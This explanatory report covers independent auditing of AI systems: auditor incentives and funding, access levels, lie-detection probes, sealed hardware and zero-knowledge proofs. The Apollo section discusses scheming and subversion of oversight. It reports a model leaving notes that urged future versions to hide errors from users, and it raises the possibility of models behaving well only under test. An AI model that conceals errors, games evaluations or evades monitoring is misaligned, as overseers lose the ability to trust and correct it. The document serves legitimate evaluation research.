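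They conclude that assessors should examine the company as a whole. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse has good reason to want that. The hospital needs to know about one product on its own wards, and configuration drift is probably its main concern.

### Apollo Research's claims about subversion

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants to build outside assessments around developers' safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes assessors who would work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, try to verify or falsify those claims, and report publicly.

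The claims concern scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to whether models ever try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

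- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
- Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. Finding no attempts supports that claim only if the company would have noticed one, so the strength of this evidence depends on the claim about detection. An assessor could test detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning in the logs and counting how many the monitors flag.

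The assessor and the developer also need to agree beforehand on what counts as subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had left notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Hiding errors from users may or may not undermine the developer's control. If the two sides haven't agreed on a definition when such notes turn up, the developer can decide that the notes don't count as subversion.

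Small changes in wording can weaken a claim. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI claims that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is easier to check than a claim about the model's tendencies, but it would still be true of a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

### When companies' claims are too vague

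An assessor who works from a company's claims needs claims that can be tested. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results as evidence that their models are not too dangerous, but usually don't explain why the results indicate safety. It says the problem is worst for biological and cyber threats. If a company never says what score would have been too dangerous, an assessor can confirm every score but can't judge whether the scores support the company's conclusion.

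This is a serious objection to letting companies word the claims on their own. It is a weaker objection to claim-based checking, because an assessor can report that a claim is untestable as written, and customers can then disregard it. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose the measures and criteria, so that a company could not limit the audit to tests it had already picked.

### The developers' view of outside assessment

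The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety processes, because internal teams know their systems far better. It says outsiders can check whether the developer's evidence supports its claims, test the claims with their own methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biology.

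Repeating a developer's test is hard because the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the company may regard as secret. Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. The Forum therefore expects assessors to concentrate on surprising or safety-critical results and those close to a danger threshold.

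Outsiders can also review the developer's reasoning, and the Forum wants them to watch for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Its example of a claim to review is that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". If Barnett and Thiergart are right, tests alone could never establish that claim.

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should complement internal safety work. An assessor who visits for three weeks cannot replace a team that tests every new version. They and the Forum disagree over who controls the outside check. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any area of concern, including areas the developer would have left out.

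## Choosing the assessor and deciding who pays

In most industries, a company that needs an audit picks the auditor, negotiates the terms and pays the bill. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of. This arrangement is appealing because the company that profits from the product also pays to have it checked, but it gives the assessor a reason to please the company.

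### How the payer influences the finding

Suppose the sepsis developer asks five assessors how they would treat awkward cases, such as a warning that arrives just as treatment begins. Under their methods, the system's catch rate would be 82%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 91%. The developer hires the assessor whose method gives 91%. Nobody has lied, but customers see only that assessor's report and don't learn about the other four methods. The effect is much like publishing only the best of several test runs.

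An assessor that already has a contract may worry about getting the next one. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they avoid saying as a result.

Bias can also be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In a test with 200 sepsis cases, it might be unclear whether the system caught 12 of them. An assessor that counts all 12 as caught, instead of half, raises the catch rate by 3 percentage points. Penalties for fraud will not prevent this, because the assessor believes its own report.

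The economist Jean Tirole set out the theory of deliberate collusion in 1986, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) applies it to vehicle testing. In this theory, a principal, such as the state, relies on a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can gain by making a side deal with the supervisor. The side deal can be a bribe or just a promise of future business. Suppose an assessor earns $40,000 a year in profit from the sepsis developer, expects five more years of work, and would lose it all by failing the system. A false pass then protects $200,000 in profit. If a regulator catches one false pass in ten, the penalty has to exceed $2 million for the assessor to expect to lose money by giving one.

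An assessor that never lies may still choose to reveal very little, as Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999. Suppose the five developers, whose systems catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of cases, can no longer prove their own rates. Buyers pay $1,000 for each percentage point and assume that any system without a certificate catches only 50%. If the market's only certifier publishes exact rates, it can earn at most $60,000, for example by charging the top three developers $20,000 each. If it instead gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, buyers expect a certified system to catch 70%, the average of the five, so the certificate is worth $20,000 to every developer. Even the best developer pays, because buyers would otherwise assume its system catches only 50%. The certifier therefore earns $100,000, and buyers learn nothing about which systems are better.

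### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and files a report with the state regulator.

The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. Plants, auditors and the regulator still told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some readings.

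Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an average audit and a modest profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Such an unannounced repeat of an assessor's work by someone else is called a back-check.
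- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was worst for airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the back-checks found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

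Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit barely moved, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

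The pollution result also depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because the experiment tested them only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the experiment included no randomised comparison of auditors with and without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. With back-checks alone, auditors would still compete for a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would not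 help if the fee did not cover the work.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, based mostly on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that the effect could fade over time if, for instance, back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study.

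### What a back-check can catch

If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files a single false reading will usually get away with it, but the risk grows quickly with repetition. The chance that five false readings all escape is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the back-checkers will repeat at least one of the five about 67% of the time.

The same method would suit the sepsis test. The system fails that test if it catches 172 or fewer of 200 cases. If it caught 165, a dishonest assessor would have to record at least eight misses as catches to pass it. If other doctors reread a random 20% of the records, they would have an 83% chance of seeing at least one of those eight. At that detection rate, the penalty needed to make honesty more profitable than cheating would fall from $2 million to about $240,000.

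The second doctors would have to sample from all 10,000 records, not just the recorded catches, because an assessor can also hide a miss by recording that the patient never had sepsis. They would read about 2,000 records, which would take about 330 hours.

Repeating a reading does not always reveal that the original was false. Pollution varies from day to day, and doctors disagree about who had sepsis, so a single discrepancy proves little. A run of discrepancies in the same direction is much stronger evidence. If honest errors are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, the chance that ten in a row help it is about one in a thousand.

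### Vehicle testing in New York

Fixing the assessor's fee does not remove the pressure to be lenient if the customer still chooses the assessor. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, but drivers can go to any licensed garage. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 testing stations between 2007 and 2010 and found that cars were more likely to pass at stations with more competitors within 0.2 miles. About 7% of cars failed overall, and with each extra competitor, roughly one more in every 100 cars that should have failed was passed.

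The effect is small, and Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors to garages at random. Busy areas might have differed in other ways, such as having newer cars, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage. They also looked at stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby.

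Drivers favoured lenient stations. Those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station also lost their repair business, which was worth far more than the test fee. New stations had few regular customers and were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. Many AI assessors are also new and need clients.

Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers could lead them to reveal everything. His certifiers commit publicly to a rule and keep to it, so buyers can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. In New York, the people who breathe the exhaust do not know which garage passed the car, which may explain why the result there was different. Competition among AI assessors is likely to help only if customers can learn how strict each one is.

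### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could have the same problem.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the agencies that support the same conclusion. The first examined one agency's ratings of CDOs, investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The second study compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more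 business at stake.

Competition did not solve the problem here either. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Agencies can also misjudge bonds in good faith, and none of these studies measures how much client pressure contributed to the crisis.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required them to charge for their ratings up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a poor rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

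### How AI assessors pay their way now

Brundage and colleagues say that organisations assessing AI generally get their funding from both philanthropy and frontier AI companies. METR, one of the best known, has refused the companies' money. It relies on donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and it does not accept gifts from the companies' employees.

Independence on these terms is expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with the leading laboratories on pay because it has to hire people who might otherwise work there. Donors have so far been willing to help. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in funding. In August 2026, METR reported some $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

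METR still needs things only the companies can give it, including access to unreleased models and large amounts of free computing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them made in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone could download.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows the effect of this dependence. METR acknowledges in the report that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It let companies drop out without public notice, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible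 nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But a developer can still influence an assessor it doesn't pay, because it decides whether to invite the assessor back.

FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tests models, takes the opposite view of fees. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, because free work would amount to a charity subsidising private companies. It limits this income to 10% of its annual revenue, so it could survive losing every developer at once much more easily than an assessor could survive losing its main client.

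The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, campaigns for independent audits but does not carry them out. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by its launch in January 2026. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

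Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees audits as a way to check compliance with standards it is writing. The insurer therefore stands to gain if AVERI persuades companies to accept audits. Two of the insurer's staff also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services".

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues describe several alternatives to having the developer pay the assessor, but do not recommend one because there is so little evidence about how they work. Each would reduce the developer's influence over the assessor but create a new conflict of interest.

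| Payer | Who favours or suggests it | Attraction | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pooled by companies and governments | Siegel-Singh; also Anthropic, according to Jefferson Public Radio | No single developer rewards the assessor | Developers may seek influence over whoever runs the fund |
| Levy on the industry | Brundage and colleagues, as an option | Steady income that one company cannot withdraw | Large contributors may lobby over the rate and how it is spent |
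| Insurers | Brundage and colleagues, who think the idea merits particular attention | An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk | Insurers care about losses they cover, and may keep findings to themselves |
| Customers | Brundage, who told Kahn that large buyers may demand audits | Customers suffer if the product fails | Each would rather let another pay, and some share the developer's interests |
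| Regulators | Brundage and colleagues, who think the idea merits particular attention | A regulator can also compel developers to take part | Assessors may avoid findings that embarrass the regulator |
| Philanthropy | METR, in practice | Donors need not care about sales | Assessors depend on a few donors, some with ties to AI companies |

A levy works best where companies are large. At 0.1% of sales, a frontier developer with $10 billion in sales would contribute $10 million a year, enough for at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. A sepsis developer with $5 million in sales would contribute $5,000. To fund 16 trials a year at $300,000 each, a hundred such developers would each have to pay about 1% of their sales, a noticeable expense for small firms.

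Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, but only about harms that lead to claims. The hospital in the running example never recognised 45 of its missed sepsis cases, and families who do not know that a warning failed are unlikely to sue over it. An insurer could profit for years from covering such a system. Payout limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to investigate catastrophic risks. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that would distinguish between them.

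Insurers may bring about AI audits sooner than regulators do. Brundage told Kahn that insurers are moving quickly, and that those selling business interruption cover could refuse to insure a company that relies on unaudited AI. He also expects pressure from investors, who want to avoid buying shares in companies with hidden risks. But investors who already own shares also stand to lose from a bad finding.

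An assessor funded by philanthropy instead of its clients may still depend on the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AVERI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic employees also plan to give away billions. The Next Web points out that such money ultimately comes from the same handful of companies, whether founders, employees or the firms give it. A donor who holds AI shares could lose money because of a finding they helped fund. Donors who worry about AI may create the opposite pressure, since an assessor that keeps finding no danger could have trouble raising funds.

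### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Gujarat's reform would be easiest to copy for ordinary products with a clear measure of success. Fifty hospitals interested in the sepsis system could each pay $6,000 into a fund for a $300,000 trial. An independent body would draw the assessor at random from a list of qualified research groups, pay a fixed fee in advance, and have other doctors reread a fifth of the records. Each hospital would still be tempted to let the other 49 pay, so a regulator or an insurer might have to make contributions compulsory.

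Frontier models are a harder case, partly because there are few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI, and many of them specialise in a single danger. A random draw that sent Apollo Research to assess biological risks would waste its expertise in AI deception. Brundage suggested to Kahn that auditors could instead combine staff from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. A fund could assign such teams at random once there were enough of them.

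Assessors would also need longer appointments. An auditor in Gujarat could take a plant's readings in a day, while an AI assessor may need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. Longer terms give the assessor and the company more time to grow close, which makes back-checks more important. Back-checks also become harder, because the second team needs the same model and much the same access as the first.

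The larger difference is that Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit. A plant that refused risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, although about 30% of plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Brundage and colleagues say frontier developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. Even if a pooled fund paid METR, a developer could still decline to give METR its next model.

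More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed a partial remedy in a September 2026 letter, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A company would then gain less by dropping a critical assessor, because the others would still have access. It would also find it harder to shop for a lenient assessor if it had to publish every group's findings. But unless the law required it to admit assessors, it could still exclude them all.

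## Deciding how much the assessor may see

After a developer admits an assessor, the two must still agree on what the assessor may see. The assessor wants to see as much as possible, because any part it cannot examine may contain a fault. The developer worries about its trade secrets, the security of its model, and the privacy of users whose conversations or records are in its logs.

These worries have some basis. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people who could only send queries to a model worked out some of its hidden features, extracted training data and trained other models on its answers. But a developer can set tight limits on access even when the public interest in the findings is high. Three outside researchers investigated a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They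 had six days and could not query the main model involved.

The assessor has secrets too. If it shares its test questions, the developer can tune the system to them, and if a hospital lends pat
 records for the test, those records must stay private. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) calls this problem of protecting both sides' secrets the "dual confidentiality dilemma".

### What each kind of access can reveal

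| Access | What it can reveal | What the developer may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the system is right on the assessor's cases | Rivals copying the model from its answers |
| Probabilities or scores | How close each decision was, and how other settings would perform | Easier copying |
| Internals | Signals that never reach the answer, such as signs of lying | Theft of the model |
| Training data | Overlap with the test, and groups of people missing from the data | Privacy breaches, copyright claims |
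| Documents and logs | Unpublished tests, known faults, who approved a release | Lawsuits, exposure of users' data |
| Staff | Whether practice follows policy, and what nobody wrote down | Unguarded remarks |
| Computing power | Rare failures, through many more trials | Cost, and less capacity for customers |
| Time | Faults that take long study to find | A delayed release |

An assessor can learn more from a system's scores than from its outputs alone. The sepsis system, for example, gives each patient a risk score and sounds an alarm at 60. An assessor that sees only the alarms can measure the catch rate at that setting, but one that sees the scores can work out the catch rate and the false alarms at every setting. It can also tell whether the patients the system missed scored 58 or 5. A hospital considering lowering the threshold to 40 needs this information, and the developer can supply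 it without revealing how the model calculates a score.

Documents and staff are the best sources on selective reporting. If a developer ran its test ten times and reported only some of the results, an assessor could not discover this by querying the system.

### The argument over black-box audits

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that assessors need to see more than a model's outputs. The same year Sarah Cen (a co-author of the 2026 study) and Rohan Alur described black-box access as a necessary minimum. The two positions are compatible because black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient.

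Later experiments gave mixed support to the case for deeper access. In one, described by Goyal and colleagues, a team that had a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, while a team that could only send queries did not. In another, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its text. Assessors could cite the first result and developers the second, but neither experiment showed how much access a given audit needs.

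### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this. They varied three resources together: how far into a model the assessor can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing power it has. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the assessor's job, and scored it on cases with known answers. They measured computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe.

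At the lowest level of access, the assessor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between question and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. In the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues tested all 100 combinations of five access levels, four query counts and five probe sizes, running each combination 64 times with different random choices.

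| Task | Question for the probe | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | Did the developer pass off the answer to another query as the answer to this one? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
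| Lying | Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Computing power and the number of queries mattered most for fairness. Larger probes cut the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 4 to 10 points. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

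A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is estimating those averages precisely. Suppose the sepsis system gives warnings for about 12% of both men and women. An assessor that tests 100 of each will typically misjudge the difference by about 4.6 percentage points. If it tests 10,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 0.5 points, without any access to the model's internals.

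The manipulation task produced the opposite result. The simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar case that the model classified the other way. A sepsis developer might do this by reporting an alarm that belonged to a slightly sicker patient. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

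Probes given only the model's answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. On average, adding the score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.69, so many of the simulated assessors would have missed a lot of manipulation. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

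For the lying task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which some language models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Access to the hidden layer nearest the answer raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access varied by model. Probes that read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On a model from the French company Mistral, they scored 0.78, and full access added 0.21. A rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give assessors of Mistral's model too little access.

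The lie detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models gave a false answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. This is a serious problem for audits, because an assessor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for.

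### An exchange rate between resources

An assessor can accept either of two combinations of resources if they give equally good results, which Goyal and colleagues describe as an exchange rate. In the lying task, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. A developer that refuses to show its model's internals could therefore offer the assessor many more queries instead, though the assessor would do better with both, which scored 0.98.

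More of one resource can't always make up for the lack of another. In the manipulation task, an assessor that saw only answers gained nothing from extra queries. A developer that knows this could look generous by offering a million queries while refusing the access that would expose it. An assessor should therefore decide what question it wants to answer before discussing what it will receive. Goyal and colleagues likewise want rules to specify the full package of access, data and computing power for each kind of audit.

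The measured rates are not yet reliable enough to apply to real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the study did not vary access to documents, staff or training data. A better method might also get more from the same resources. The study's maps of equal performance show the best of 64 runs on the test cases, so luck inflates the results, as it does when a developer publishes its best run. An assessor also cannot calculate the rate during its own audit, because that requires full access and known answers. It has to use a rate from research on similar models, and the gap between Gemma and Mistral's model suggests that this is risky.

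### Reading on site

For material that is too sensitive to hand over but safe enough to show, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team see it on the company's premises under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. For example, two of the sepsis assessor's staff could read the full list of test runs at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They would tell their colleagues only how many runs there were and whether the published one was typical. Companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems.

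On-site reading needs no new technology and suits documents and interviews well. But everyone else has to trust the two readers, who cannot forget what they saw if they later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The assessor would need some assurance that the summary was complete, especially if the developer had supplied the AI.

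### Running a sealed test

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use one when the developer will not show its model and the assessor will not show its test:

1. The assessor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
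2. The sealed environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running.
3. The developer and the assessor check the signature. The developer encrypts its model and the assessor encrypts its test, so that only the sealed environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result.
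5. A public log receives a signed record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.

The hospital could use this method to test the sepsis system on 10,000 patients' records without showing them to the developer. The test might show that the system caught 183 of 200 cases, but the assessor could not look at the 17 missed patients to find out what they had in common. The two sides could agree to release more detail, but this would reveal more about the model or the patients.

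Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because its sealed environment ran on ordinary processors, while AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, against 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor outside it and $0.12 on a GPU. The sealed environment therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

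The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed copy, which answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. If a developer sealed only a compressed copy, customers would be unsure how the full product performs.

Newer GPUs can run sealed tests themselves, and the slowdown from sealing has fallen sharply. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that sealing reduced the work a GPU could do by 11.5% to 20.2% when it handled many requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that sealed models on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can run almost as fast as unsealed ones after some tuning.

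The harder problem is trusting the hardware. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplied the sealed environment. Researchers have found several ways to attack such environments. The parties could run the test on several companies' hardware and each decide whose signature to believe, but then a flaw in any one company's hardware could expose the model or the questions.

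In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that determined states could get around checks built into chips until much more research is done. A maker of hospital software has far fewer means of tampering with a chip than a state does, so sealed hardware is probably good enough for the sepsis test.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model without disclosing it. The assessor then supplies the test, and the developer runs it and produces a proof that the committed model gave the reported result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

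*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to training data. With its system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. An outsider can then ask a question about either, such as whether the data contains a particular copyrighted picture, and the developer proves its answer.

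Checking whether a small film-recommendation system was suppressing a title cost $0.42 for an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1 point. A copyright check on about 1,000 flower pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit, which required training the recommendation system twice to see how a change would affect it, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this cost with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. However, their models were far smaller than a modern language model.

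Proofs for language models used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a 400-billion-parameter model. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, and someone else can check a proof in about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, proving the results for 10,000 patients' records of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours.

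That is still 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A company could afford this for an occasional audit more easily than for every answer it sells.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a lower overhead of 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A test of 10,000 such requests would cost $640. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them, or two such tests, would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

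### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid and still describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. FlashProve and Sable both use a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services normally use decimals that the computer rounds. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two can give different answers, particularly on long texts. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Their scores on a large set of exam questions were closer, at 81.8% and 83.2%. FlashProve also covers only texts of up to 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

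The developer may also have built the model to pass the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can obtain a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that scores below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined in the paper were at least partly open to this kind of cheating.

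To prevent a developer from fitting its model to the test, the developer must commit to the model before it sees any of the test data, and the assessor must draw that data independently of the model and its training. A developer that runs the test itself learns the questions, so the assessor also needs new ones for each audit. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the proof hides the model's weights but the test questions are public. A sealed environment can keep both secret, which makes it the better choice for an assessor that wants to reuse an expensive set of patients' records.

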